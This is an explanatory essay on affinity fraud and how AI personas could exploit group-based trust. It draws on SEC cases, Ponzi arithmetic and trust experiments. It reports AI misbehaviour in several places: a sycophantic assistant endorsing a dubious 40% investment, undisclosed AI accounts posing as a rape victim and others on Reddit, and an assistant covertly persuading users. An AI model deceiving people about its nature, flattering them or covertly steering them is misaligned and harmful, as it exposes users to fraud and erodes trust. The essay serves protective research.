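# How AI personas could exploit group-based trust: lessons from affinity fraud research

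## Affinity fraud and AI personas

Affinity fraud is investment fraud in which the fraudster targets members of an identifiable group and either belongs to the group, pretends to, or wins over its leaders. The group may be a congregation, an immigrant community, a profession or a military unit. Its members tend to trust one another without checking, and the fraudster exploits this. Criminologists, economists and psychologists have learned a good deal about how this works between people. AI systems can now hold long conversations, keep up a character and imitate a particular person's face and voice, so they could in principle earn that trust or gain it by deception. It is uncertain how much of the older research applies to AI systems, because nearly all of it concerns human fraudsters.

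### What sets affinity fraud apart

According to *Affinity Fraud*, an advice page for investors from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American investment markets, fraudsters "frequently are (or pretend to be) members of the group" they target. They almost always sell a fake investment or lie about an investment's risks, record or promoter. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* adds that they often enlist respected leaders to spread the word, and that those leaders may believe in the investment and lose their own money in it. Past SEC cases include a scheme with 11 investors among Persian Jews in Los Angeles and one with more than 400 investors, mostly Cuban exiles in South Florida. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Polices Affinity Fraudsters Despite Enforcement Sea Change* (2026) counted at least ten new affinity fraud complaints in a year, with victims among Hindus near San Francisco,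 Ismaili Muslims in Texas and Nigerian Americans in Milwaukee.

Leor Moshe, an active member of the Orthodox Jewish community in Toms River, New Jersey, raised at least $47 million between 2019 and 2023 for a company that he said made short-term loans to small businesses. The SEC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that most of the people he defrauded knew little about investing and trusted him because they shared a community and social circles. He promised returns of between 22% and 53% on one-year investments. When one investor asked for a list of borrowers, Moshe replied that it was confidential. At least 13 investors received a Heter Iska, a contract that recasts an interest-bearing loan, which Jewish law forbids, as a partnership with shared profits. For some of them, this religious contract was the only formal document. Investors lost more than $25 million. Wildstein (2026) reported in *Toms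 River man admits $47 million fraud targeting Orthodox Jewish community* that Moshe has pleaded guilty to wire fraud. The SEC's claims against two men he paid to find investors remain allegations.

In a cold-call scam, by contrast, a stranger poses as a broker or bank official and has to create enough excitement or alarm during the call to get a payment. A victim who has doubts can hang up without offending anyone. A romance scam relies on a relationship, but one the fraudster builds for the purpose. NASAA (the association of North American securities regulators) and three other US bodies describe a scheme, commonly called romance-baiting, in which fraudsters hide their identities, approach targets online or by text, gain their trust over time and then sell them a fake investment.

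Affinity fraud exploits trust that existed before the fraud, much of it in people other than the fraudster. The victim's cousin or workmate vouches for the investment, and turning it down can look like an insult to that person. Each success also makes the next one easier, because victims recommend the investment to others in the group. Victims of online romance fraud do not usually recommend their supposed partner to others in this way.

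Regulators sometimes treat affinity fraud and romance-baiting as the same thing. Washington State's list of investor threats for 2026, which appears in Daily Fly's *Washington financial regulators warn investors of top fraud threats for 2026*, has "Affinity or 'Pig Butchering' Schemes" (the latter is slang for romance-baiting) as a single entry at the top. The entry describes online relationships that lead to fake investment platforms, which fits romance-baiting but poorly describes what happened in Toms River.

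### How a Ponzi scheme pays

Many affinity frauds are Ponzi schemes, in which the organiser pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. Suppose ten members of a congregation each pay in $1,000 and the organiser promises them 10% a month. The organiser keeps $2,900 and invests nothing, which leaves $7,100. Each member expects $100 a month, or $1,000 in all, so the money covers seven months of payments with $100 left over.

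For those seven months the payments arrive on time, and each of the ten investors can honestly tell friends that the investment pays. In the eighth month the organiser owes $1,000 but has only $100. If the scheme stops there, each investor has received $700 back and lost $300.

New money postpones that day, but each newcomer's $1,000 leaves only $710 after the organiser's cut and adds $100 to every later month's bill. Two newcomers are enough to get through month eight. By the end of month twelve the organiser needs to have found ten in total, and the monthly bill has doubled to $2,000. To keep paying, the organiser has to increase the number of investors by about 14% a month (0.10 divided by 0.71), doubling it roughly every five months. Even if nobody asked for the original $1,000 back, a congregation of 1,000 people would run out of recruits in about three and a half years.

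*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) gives 29% as the average organiser's share in its introduction, but in its table the mean is 22.8% and the median 13.2%. The discrepancy has little effect on the example, since at 13.2% the money lasts eight months instead of seven.

### How large these schemes are, and how often they use a group

Deason and colleagues took their figures from SEC court filings and press releases on 376 schemes that the agency prosecuted between 1988 and 2012.

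| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Money invested | $14.7 million | $208 million |
| Number of investors | 150 | 3,127 |
| Investment per person | $87,700 | $431,200 |
| Organiser's share | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Duration | 3.1 years | 4.3 years |

A few giants, such as Bernard Madoff's and Allen Stanford's, pull the means far above the medians. The median describes the ordinary case better, and 150 people is about the size of a modest congregation. Ordinary schemes also promise less than the one above: the median for the highest return on offer was 25% a year. With that promise and a 13.2% cut, the first investors' money would cover about three and a half years of payments without a single recruit. (Medians for separate measures need not describe any one scheme, so this is a rough guide only.)

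The SEC's documents mentioned family or friends of the organiser among the victims in 10.6% of the schemes, a religion shared by the organiser and victims in 10.4%, a shared ethnicity in 7.2%, and clients of the organiser's legitimate business in 1.0%. Deason and colleagues report that 46% of schemes had an affinity link or elderly victims. That figure is almost certainly too high as a measure of how often victims and organisers shared a group. It includes 17% for elderly victims, although the typical organiser was 45. It also equals the sum of the five categories, although nearly 10% of the schemes fell into at least two of them. If each scheme is counted once, the total is at most about 36%, or 29% without the elderly category. Religion and ethnicity together account for at most 18%.

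Each additional kind of affinity link between organiser and victims was associated with a scheme lasting about 20% longer, other things being equal. In their abstract, the researchers present affinity as helping schemes succeed more generally, whether measured by duration, money raised or the organiser's cut, but in their regressions only the effect on duration is statistically significant. Paying people to recruit predicted the amount of money raised, with schemes that did so raising about 60% more.

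The evidence on whether religious states have more schemes is mixed. Utah had 5.6 schemes per million people, more than anywhere except Washington, DC, and the researchers point to the religion that many of its residents share. Yet across all the states, those with more religious adherents had fewer schemes when population and other factors were held constant. Neither finding is strong evidence, because population and religious membership rise together and there are only 51 data points.

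All these numbers describe schemes that the SEC found and took to court, so they leave out frauds that a congregation settled quietly or that never came to light. Affinity frauds are probably missed more often than others because, as the SEC warns, their victims often try to work things out within the group instead of going to the authorities. Deason and colleagues also had to record "no link" whenever the documents didn't mention one. Both problems lower the percentages, but enforcement priorities can raise them. Bloomberg Law notes that the SEC, under its previous leadership, ran an initiative on fraud against minority groups, and an agency that looks harder at some communities will find more fraud there.

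The result on duration has a similar weakness. Victims in a close group may go on trusting for longer, as the researchers suggest, or they may stop trusting just as soon but complain later, and prosecution records cannot show which. Surveys ask people directly, so they can include frauds that were never prosecuted. Deason and colleagues cite two publications from 1995 reporting that attempts at fraud succeeded significantly more often when the victim knew, or knew of, the fraudster. But surveys still miss losses that people hide or have not noticed.

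### Five steps

Few cases show every stage clearly, but an affinity fraud in full has five.

1. Shared identity. The fraudster is, or appears to be, one of the group. Members respond with group-based trust, which is trust in a person because of a shared membership and without knowledge of that person's record.
2. Endorsement by leaders. A trusted member or leader lends support and so persuades others to join. Such an endorser may know of the fraud or may be its next victim.
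3. Spread through the group. Investors tell relatives and friends, as they did in Finland's Wincapita scheme and Canada's Eron, and some organisers pay for introductions. The SEC alleges that Moshe's two recruiters brought in about half of his money.
4. Long relationships that lead to compliance. After months of friendship and punctual payments, members find the next request easier to grant and an awkward question harder to ask.
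5. Silence afterwards. Harrington and Leslie (2023), in *Toward a Multilevel Sociology of Fraud*, go back to a 1952 essay by the sociologist Erving Goffman on "cooling the mark out". The swindler's accomplices help the victim to accept the loss and the shame, the victim tells nobody, and the fraud carries on.

The first and fourth steps rest on different kinds of trust, a distinction Deason and colleagues borrow from the sociologist Lynne Zucker. Characteristics-based trust depends on what a person is, for instance a fellow believer, while process-based trust depends on how that person has behaved in past dealings. An impostor can claim the right characteristics on the first day, but a record of dealings takes time to build or fake.

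### AI personas

Current chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce language. An AI persona is a stable character that such a system presents to people, with a name, a manner and often a history. Its operator is the person or company that deploys it and sets its instructions. A persona is disclosed if the operator tells people it is an AI, and undisclosed if it passes as human.

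A community assistant is a disclosed persona that serves a group under the group's name. A parish might use one to answer questions about when the food bank opens or which form a newly arrived family needs. People can extend some of their trust in the parish to the assistant without anyone lying to them.

An AI companion is a persona disclosed as an AI and used for friendship, romance or emotional support. For example, a widower might tell one about his day every evening. A companion doesn't need a group, and its closest counterpart in affinity fraud is the fourth step, the long relationship.

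An undisclosed fake member joins the group posing as a real person. In a neighbourhood parents' chat, it might be a friendly newcomer who swaps recipes and grumbles about the school bus. Investment fraudsters already use invented characters like this. CryptoSlate's *SEC filings reveal the multi-million dollar trap* describes an SEC case about WhatsApp "investment clubs" in which a "professor" and an "assistant" led each group and allegedly promised high returns from AI-generated trading signals. AI was part of the sales pitch, but it may not have written the professor's messages, since people could have typed them all.

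The last kind is the imitation of a real leader. David Amron, an American surgeon, found a fake video on Facebook in which he appeared to sell a $50 cream for a condition he treats. AARP, the US organisation for older people, reports that the imitation convinced some of his own patients to buy the cream. Fraudsters have cloned pastors too. An imitator exploits trust that the real leader spent years earning, whereas a fake member has to build trust from nothing. Fraudsters can also easily combine the two. CheckFirst's *Top investment scams to watch for in Alberta in 2026* (2026) warns Albertans to expect both realistic videos of people they trust and friendly group chats.

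Any of these personas can do harm through misuse, in which a person directs an AI system to deceive or exploit others, or through misalignment, in which the system pursues aims or shows behaviour that its developers and operator did not intend. If a thief gets hold of the parish assistant's instructions and makes it recommend his fund, that is misuse, and there is a culprit for the police to look for. But even if nobody has tampered with the assistant, it might tell a parishioner that her cousin's offer of 40% a year sounds like a fine opportunity, because its training has left it with a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. This tendency, called sycophancy, is a form of misalignment. The cousin may be a crook, but he is not directing the assistant. Some cases are harder to classify. A company might train a companion to keep people talking and end up with users who cannot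 do without it, which the company did not intend but still profits from.

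## How shared identity produces trust

An affinity fraud starts with people trusting a stranger from their own group, which they might do for two reasons. They may think well of their group and so expect its members to be more honest than outsiders. Or they may expect members to look after each other, however those members treat everyone else. If people are counting on this loyalty, a fraudster has to both look like a member and let his victims know that he recognises them as members.

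### Experiments on trusting strangers

Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi (2009) tested the two explanations against each other in *Group-Based Trust in Strangers*. Each participant chose to receive an unknown amount of money from one of two strangers, one from the participant's own university or major and the other from a different one. Both strangers had the same sum to divide and could give the participant as much or as little of it as they liked.

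Participants strongly preferred to rely on the stranger from their own group, even when that group had the worse reputation, so a high opinion of their own group can't explain this. The preference disappeared when participants believed the stranger didn't know which group they belonged to. This result and the amounts they expected to receive both fit the explanation that participants trusted fellow members because they expected fair or generous treatment as fellow members.

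Participants in those studies had to pick one stranger or the other, whereas an investor can usually keep the money. In *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, Platow, Foddy and colleagues added the option of trusting nobody. Even with that option, people were more likely to trust a member of their own group over an outsider when each side knew the other's membership than when only the participant knew. This held for existing groups and for "minimal" groups, which experimenters create on the spot with no history or shared beliefs.

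A fraudster therefore gains by making the shared membership explicit. The Heter Iska that some of Leor Moshe's investors received probably did this rather well, because it showed them that Moshe knew they were observant Jews too.

In experiments, the average effect of shared membership is modest. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled studies of whether people will give something up to benefit others, and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a random person dealing with a fellow member will be more cooperative than a random person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if membership made no difference. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations when each person's result depended on what the others did, but only 0.19 when it didn't, as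 when one person divides a sum and the other has no say. The gap was also larger when both sides knew they shared a group, which is consistent with Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi's findings.

Balliet and colleagues also found that the gap comes from favouring one's own group rather than from hostility to others. So a congregation that is friendly to outsiders can still be easy to defraud from within.

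The cause of this favouritism is less clear. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a review of research with economic games, describes two possible causes. People may care more about the welfare of fellow members, or they may expect them to behave differently from outsiders. A fraudster can exploit either. One investor might hand over money because she is sure that a man from her church would never cheat her, and another because he wants to help a young man from his church get started.

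### What a sign of membership is worth

Trusting fellow members is often sensible, but it depends on how likely they are to be honest. Suppose a man asks a woman to invest $1,000. If he is honest, she gains $200, and if he isn't, she loses the $1,000. If p is the probability that he is honest, her average gain is 200p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars. This is positive only if p is greater than 1,000/1,200, or about 83%.

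If 70 of every 100 people who make such offers are honest, she should refuse, because she would lose $160 on average.

But she can also look for signs of membership, such as the right greeting, the name of a teacher everyone remembers, or an opinion about the new rabbi. Suppose 90% of the honest people show these signs but only 20% of the dishonest ones do, because the signs are hard for outsiders to learn. Then 63 of the 70 honest people and 6 of the 30 dishonest ones show them, so 91% of the people who show the signs are honest. She should accept when she sees the signs, and on average she gains about $96.

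Finally, suppose AI makes the signs easy to produce, so that 80% of the dishonest people can show them. There are still 63 honest people with the signs, but now there are 24 dishonest ones, so the chance that a man with the signs is honest falls to 72%, and she should refuse. But he looks and sounds the same as before, so if she uses the old odds, she will still estimate a 91% chance that he is honest, invest, and lose about $131 on average. The signs stop justifying the investment once about 42% of dishonest people can show them.

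These percentages are invented, and the real ones would be very hard to measure, but the example shows which frauds AI would change. A fraudster who grew up in the community could always show every sign of membership, so AI helps him little. It helps impostors, who used to be kept out because the signs were hard to fake. It also harms honest members, because people who learn the new odds will trust them less too.

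"Honest" in this example has to mean honest towards her in particular. If Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi are right, the signs reassure her because she expects members to treat each other fairly. A man could treat fellow members fairly and still cheat strangers.

### Shared identity and the victims of fraud

None of the experiments so far involved a fraudster, but Dearden, Jasperson and Miller (2024) came closer in *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* by asking 1,030 Americans which of two men they would invest with.

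Respondents' options included Andrew and Jim. Andrew goes to the respondent's church, where people respect him and others already invest with him. He needs money quickly for an e-business, trades with machine learning software, and expects returns of 50% to 300% a year. Jim, a stockbroker with a finance degree and no personal connection to the respondent, expects about 6%. Respondents chose Andrew 36.2% of the time.

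More religious people were more likely to choose Andrew. Each extra point on the 21-point religiosity scale raised the odds by about 4%. Based on the coefficients in the simpler of the two main models, a respondent with average scores on the other measures would have about a 30% chance of choosing him at the bottom of the scale and a 49% chance at the top. Religiosity still explained little of the variation between people. Older people were less likely to choose him, contrary to stereotypes of fraud victims, with each additional year of age lowering the odds by about 2%.

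In their abstract, Dearden and colleagues also link the choice to trust, "to a lesser extent", but that relationship is not statistically significant in any test in the full results. This is only weak evidence against group-based trust, because the researchers asked how much respondents trusted "people in general", and someone can trust fellow Baptists completely and the general public hardly at all.

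The bigger problem is that Andrew and Jim differ in too many ways. Some respondents may have liked Andrew's church connection, and others may have liked his promise of 300% a year. To separate these, the survey would have needed a version of Andrew who made the same promises but went to a different church. Respondents without a church also had to imagine one, which could by itself make religious people respond more strongly to Andrew. All of the choices were hypothetical. The survey ran in the last week of March 2020, just after stock markets had crashed, when a stockbroker's forecast of a steady 6% may not have been very persuasive. Of the 2,253 people who started it, more than half refused consent, rushed it or didn't finish.

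The sociologist Christopher Yenkey studied victims of a real fraud at Nyaga, Kenya's largest stockbroker. Between late 2006 and early 2008, the firm's agents stole cash and shares from about a quarter of its 100,000 clients. Members of Kenya's largest ethnic group, the Kikuyu, owned and ran the firm and made up about 60% of its clients. Yenkey and assistants from six ethnic groups sorted 20,000 surnames by ethnicity, covering 94% of investors in the market. He then compared Nyaga's client list with claims to the state fund that compensates defrauded investors.

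According to Chicago Booth, where Yenkey then worked, a corrupt broker was almost 20% more likely to steal from a client of his own ethnic group. In areas that saw violence after the disputed election of December 2007, the risk to these clients was nearly double, and Kikuyu investors were about 40% more likely to choose a Kikuyu broker. The violence came near the end of the thefts, so it probably marks places where relations between groups were already tense. Wealthy clients from the broker's own group were twice as likely to be victims as poorer ones.

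Yenkey's explanation, in *The Outsider's Advantage* (American Journal of Sociology, 2018), is that people ask members of their own group fewer questions at the start and check on them less afterwards. A broker who wants to steal unnoticed will look for clients who scrutinize him less. Suspicious clients from rival groups were harder targets.

The money and the thefts in the Kenyan case were real, so it is much better evidence than the survey. But it depends on who filed claims. The records understate how often the brokers stole from Kikuyu victims if those victims were more forgiving or less watchful, and overstate it if they found it easier to get a claim through. Nyaga was also an unusual affinity fraud because it was a genuine brokerage that served nearly every ethnic group. Its agents took money from existing accounts, so they didn't need to talk anyone into a fake investment. The case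 is therefore good evidence that shared identity affects whom people choose and who gets robbed, but it provides little evidence about how a fraudster wins someone over.

Nyaga's clients then had to find a new firm if they wanted to keep trading, and Kikuyu ran 15 of the 35 available. *Fraud and Market Participation* (Yenkey, 2017) found that Kikuyu clients were more likely than clients from rival groups to stay in the market, and more likely to pick another Kikuyu firm. Yenkey interprets this as a difference in whom the clients blamed, with the Kikuyu blaming Nyaga and outsiders blaming the Kikuyu. Some victims invested more than before, through less trustworthy firms.

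If people react this way to impostors, the woman in the example will be slow to correct her 91% estimate. She will see each fraud as the act of one bad individual, when it is also evidence that the signs of membership have become less reliable.

### AI that passes as a member

In the experiments with students, a group label was enough for participants to trust a stranger they knew nothing else about. An undisclosed AI persona might also need only a label, provided people believe it. The research on trust between people would then apply to the persona, because those trusting it would think they were dealing with a person.

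Researchers at the University of Zurich in effect field-tested AI personas like these on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts without telling anyone (Willison 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* puts the total at 1,783 comments. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to someone who has changed their view, and the AI-generated comments earned 137 of them, or about one for every 13 comments.

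Some of the AI accounts had invented identities. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand for harmful content. In a draft of their results, described in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, measured by the deltas users award to comments that change their views.

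That comparison needs some caution, because people come to this forum asking for counter-arguments and give up nothing by awarding a delta. The overall figure also doesn't separate the effect of the invented identities from that of the arguments. Measuring what the rape victim's story added would require posting the same argument with and without it. The identities also mostly offered something other than shared membership. A trauma counsellor claims expertise, and a Black critic of Black Lives Matter claims an experience that many readers of the forum won't share. The accounts did share the forum itself with their readers, and they passed as ordinary participants there for four months. The results are good evidence that AI can get into a group unnoticed and argue well there, but only weak evidence that it can get people to trust it as one of their own.

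The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025, and many people were angry. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules forbid AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

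The university's ethics commission had already investigated the matter and formally warned the principal investigator. It declined to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings important. Reddit then announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) quotes a university statement that the researchers had decided not to publish. The persuasion figures therefore come from a preliminary draft whose authors withheld their names.

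Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would keep trusting that they weren't talking to bots. The next honest member who writes on that forum that she survived a rape will find some readers less willing to believe her.

### AI that people know to be AI

Earning trust as a group member is harder for a persona that is disclosed as a machine. The most direct test of whether people respond to a machine's group identity is *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed an issue of their choice with an AI chatbot. The chatbot presented itself as a supporter of either the participant's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant.

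Participants who talked to an agreeable bot from the other party felt about 4 points warmer towards that party's real supporters than participants whose own-party bot had agreed with them. When an own-party bot disagreed with them, participants concluded that their own party was further from their views than they had thought. Nearly all of these effects were gone a month later, but this last one persisted at 3.9 points, down from 5.4.

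Participants took the chatbot's opinions as evidence of what their fellow partisans think, which would be odd if they regarded its party as make-believe. A community assistant might similarly shape what members believe their community approves of, including an investment. However, participants did not change their own positions on the issue.

Kim and colleagues' only result on trust itself is exploratory. Trust in AI was highest after a conversation with an own-party bot that agreed, but it is hard to know how much of that is due to the party and how much to the agreement. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)* reports that people trusted a chatbot less when it always opposed their view, and suggests that theories of social identity may extend to AI. But a bot that contradicts whatever the user says can look inconsistent as well as unfriendly, and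 people might distrust it for the inconsistency alone.

Conversations with a single chatbot don't involve the rest of the group. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide 12 points in each of ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to their opponents, so any difference in treatment came from the label. The results below are for groups with both kinds of label.

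| | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which the final deal included the player | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings in deals that included the player | £0.996 | £0.873 |
| Opening offer from a human-labelled player facing one opponent of each kind | 3.33 points | 2.39 points |

Players with the AI label earned about 18% less, mostly because they got worse terms and only partly because others left them out. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds. It was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human (£0.148) as when they described it as independent (£0.160), although Godazgar and colleagues cannot rule out a small difference. These results suggest that people don't favour machines the way they favour other humans, even when the machine acts for a person who stands to earn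 less.

An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers found no such penalty. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) grouped three people with a computer player that was introduced as either a human or an AI. In each round, players decided how much of 100 tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5 and shared out equally. The 236 participants gave about the same amount whether the computer player was labeled a human or an AI, and the researchers ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens.

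Players in that game saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what the AI had contributed. They also couldn't withhold contributions from it without withholding them from the two other humans. Afterwards, participants described the AI more as a tool than as a teammate. In a parents' group chat, where every message has a name on it, members could single out an AI much as the bargainers did.

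### What a label does to persuasion

Labeling a message as AI-written mostly doesn't make people harder to persuade, although the bargaining results suggest it should. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest read nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about 1 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. Among older participants, the rise was about 3 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one.

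*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content (2025)* reports a similar split. An AI label made people rate the content as less accurate and lose some interest in the policy it described, but did not significantly change their support for it.

The same label can reduce a player's earnings by 18% but barely weaken an argument, probably because readers can judge an argument on its content without relying on the writer's goodwill. Bargainers and investors have to think about the other party's intentions. An investment pitch combines a claim about returns, which people may find just as convincing from a machine, with a request for money, which depends on trusting the recipient. The experiments on policy messages test only how people respond to claims. Gallegos and colleagues also point out that their messages were logical and full of evidence, and they expect the label to reduce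 persuasion more when appeals sound more human. Affinity fraud relies heavily on such appeals.

It seems to matter more whose side people think the AI is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economics with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the other side. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%. Of those who saw it, 22.1% abandoned the mistaken belief altogether, compared with 34.4% of those who saw no warning. A milder warning of bias against their party also reduced persuasion, but a notice about bias in general, which AI companies try to correct, had significantly less effect than either.

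People who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more, as one might with a political opponent. So people can place an AI in an opposing group, and it loses influence when they do, although ChatGPT kept nearly three-quarters of its persuasive effect even after the strong warning. Among humans, Balliet and his colleagues found that the effect of group membership comes mainly from favour towards one's own group, but there is still little evidence that an AI gains a comparable advantage by joining that group.

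A longer experiment gives some reason to doubt that trust in an AI readily turns into influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views (2026)* studied an assistant named OurAI with 3,160 participants. Their trust in it grew over the weeks before the persuasion began. The assistant then argued for or against a universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. Participants knew it was an AI, but it didn't reveal that it aimed to persuade them. After eight weeks, their views had hardly changed.

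The one exception came from an analysis that the researchers added afterwards. People who had an opening for such a conversation on the day of the final survey showed a small shift. The finding is tentative because these people selected themselves by what they chose to talk about. It is still worth following up, because a fraudster only needs to influence someone long enough to get one payment.

### Fate and faith

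One objection is that a machine cannot really belong to a group when everyone knows it is a machine. It doesn't pray, even if it can recite prayers, and it has no savings to lose if the community's investments fail and no neighbours to face afterwards.

Research on human trust gives this some support. In the student experiments, people trusted fellow members because they expected members to favour one another, and a machine has no obvious reason to have such loyalties. The results that Balliet and his co-authors pooled also support it, since favouritism was more than twice as strong when people's outcomes in the game depended on one another. In the bargaining experiment, people gave worse terms to a supposed AI even when it represented someone who could lose money.

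But the same research shows that people don't need much in common to trust each other. Members of the minimal groups that Platow and his co-authors used had no shared fate or faith, but they still trusted each other because of a label the experimenters gave them. When nobody's result depends on anyone else's, people still favour their own group slightly, by 0.19 standard deviations. The party of Kim and colleagues' chatbot affected how people felt about real Democrats and Republicans, even though the chatbot had no stake in American politics.

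Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, go further and argue that membership depends on a community's decision, not on an entity's nature. A community can count something as a person even if it has no mind. In 2017 New Zealand granted legal personhood to the Whanganui River, which the local Māori regard as an ancestor. They imagine a "digital elder", an AI that keeps a small community's language and history and has taught its children and advised its leaders for generations. The young people there might well regard it as one of their own. Leibo and colleagues also warn that AI companions could exploit such feelings. This is a thought experiment that would take generations to test, but it does undermine the claim that a community could never accept something it knows to be a machine as a member.

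The effect of shared religion on trust is harder to test than the effect of shared fate. The closest evidence comes from studies of robot preachers, although these are more about a leader's authority than about trust between fellow members.

Some people may trust a machine because it is not one of them. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans (2025)*, participants who trusted people less tended to trust AI more. This is only a correlation, but it suggests another way an AI persona could gain trust. A member tired of the congregation's quarrels might take financial advice from an assistant because it belongs to no faction.

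A community assistant could appeal both to members who trust the parish and to those who are tired of it. We can't tell from the bargaining experiment whether the parish's backing would overcome the penalty for being an AI, because the supposed AIs represented people who were strangers to the other players. A better test would show members of a real congregation the same harmless investment offer from an assistant with the congregation's name, the same assistant without it, and a human member. It would then count how many asked for the paperwork before agreeing.

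## How endorsement by leaders transfers trust

Shared identity makes members willing to hear a fraudster out, but some will still want to know whether the investment is real. If a leader they trust has already approved it, many will stop asking. The fraudster therefore has to convince only the leader, who often persuades the other members in good faith.

### How a leader comes to believe

*The optics of fraud* (Perri and Brody, 2012) describes the usual sequence. The fraudster first persuades a respected leader that the investment is genuine and will help the group socially and economically. He then uses the leader as a "pawn" to win over followers, who assume that anyone the leader supports is trustworthy.

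Perri and Brody attribute leaders' failure to check an investment partly to projection bias, which here means judging someone else's character by one's own. A pastor who would never cheat his congregation meets a man who prays as he does and assumes that this man wouldn't either. The pastor may also avoid looking closely because he wants the new roof or the jobs that the investment is supposed to pay for, or because asking a fellow believer for audited accounts can feel like an accusation. If the investment is a Ponzi scheme, he may also have received months of punctual payments before he recommends it.

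A sincere endorser is probably more useful to a fraudster than a bribed one, because he has no lie to remember and may have his own savings in the scheme. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, describe "credibility enhancing displays", which are actions that would be a serious sacrifice for someone who didn't believe what he professed. The standard example is eating a mushroom to show that it isn't poisonous. A leader who invests his retirement money likewise shows that he believes in the investment, but not that it is sound.

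Followers may take his belief as a sign that he has checked. Suppose 20 members each have a 10% chance of spotting a fraud if they look into it themselves, and anyone who spots it warns the others. The group then has an 88% chance of finding out. If they all leave the checking to a leader who has a 50% chance, the group's chance falls to 50%, even though he is five times as good at this as any of them. If the members had kept checking as well, it would have risen to 94%. The leader's opinion is useful in itself, and the harm comes from the checks that the members no longer make. (The example assumes that members make their checks independently and speak up about what they find, which they may not do if their leader punishes questions.)

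Perri and Brody relied on published articles and web material and took no measurements of their own. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't estimate how much a leader's endorsement helps a scheme. The closest figure comes from Deason and colleagues, who found that schemes with paid recruiters raised about 60% more money, but paid recruiters are not necessarily leaders.

### Steve Atwater and Kirk Wright

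Kirk Wright ran International Management Associates, an Atlanta investment firm with several hedge funds. According to InvestmentNews' *NFL stars who've flagged their advisers*, he hired Steve Atwater, a former National Football League (NFL) star, to solicit investors. Atwater reportedly also invested $2.7 million of his own. By 2006 the firm had taken in more than $150 million, and Wright had lost almost all of it while sending clients statements that showed huge gains.

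Atwater, several other former players, one player's spouse and some investment companies they controlled invested about $20 million in 2004 and 2005. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard their later lawsuit, wrote that the investors did not know Wright was running a Ponzi scheme. Wright was convicted of fraud and money laundering in 2008 and died before sentencing. Prosecutors did not charge Atwater. He worked for Wright and so had an interest in finding investors, but his own $2.7 million investment would be hard to explain if he had known about the fraud.

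The players had also relied on their union, the NFL Players Association, which had listed Wright and his partner as registered financial advisers. According to Midpage's case summary, *Stephen D. Atwater v. The National Football League* (2010), the league and the union had investigated both men. The players argued that the background checks were inadequate and, according to Courthouse News, said they would never have invested if the league and union had done their research.

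They lost because, as Rankin (2010) reported, the court held that the league's collective bargaining agreement made players solely responsible for their own finances and therefore blocked the lawsuit. The judges did not have to decide how well anyone had checked Wright. A player reading the list could reasonably have thought that the union had done the checking for him, although the agreement left it to him.

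The case is good evidence that an endorser can be a victim, but weaker evidence about why the other players invested. Some may have done so because of Atwater, some because of the list, and some because Wright's returns looked very good.

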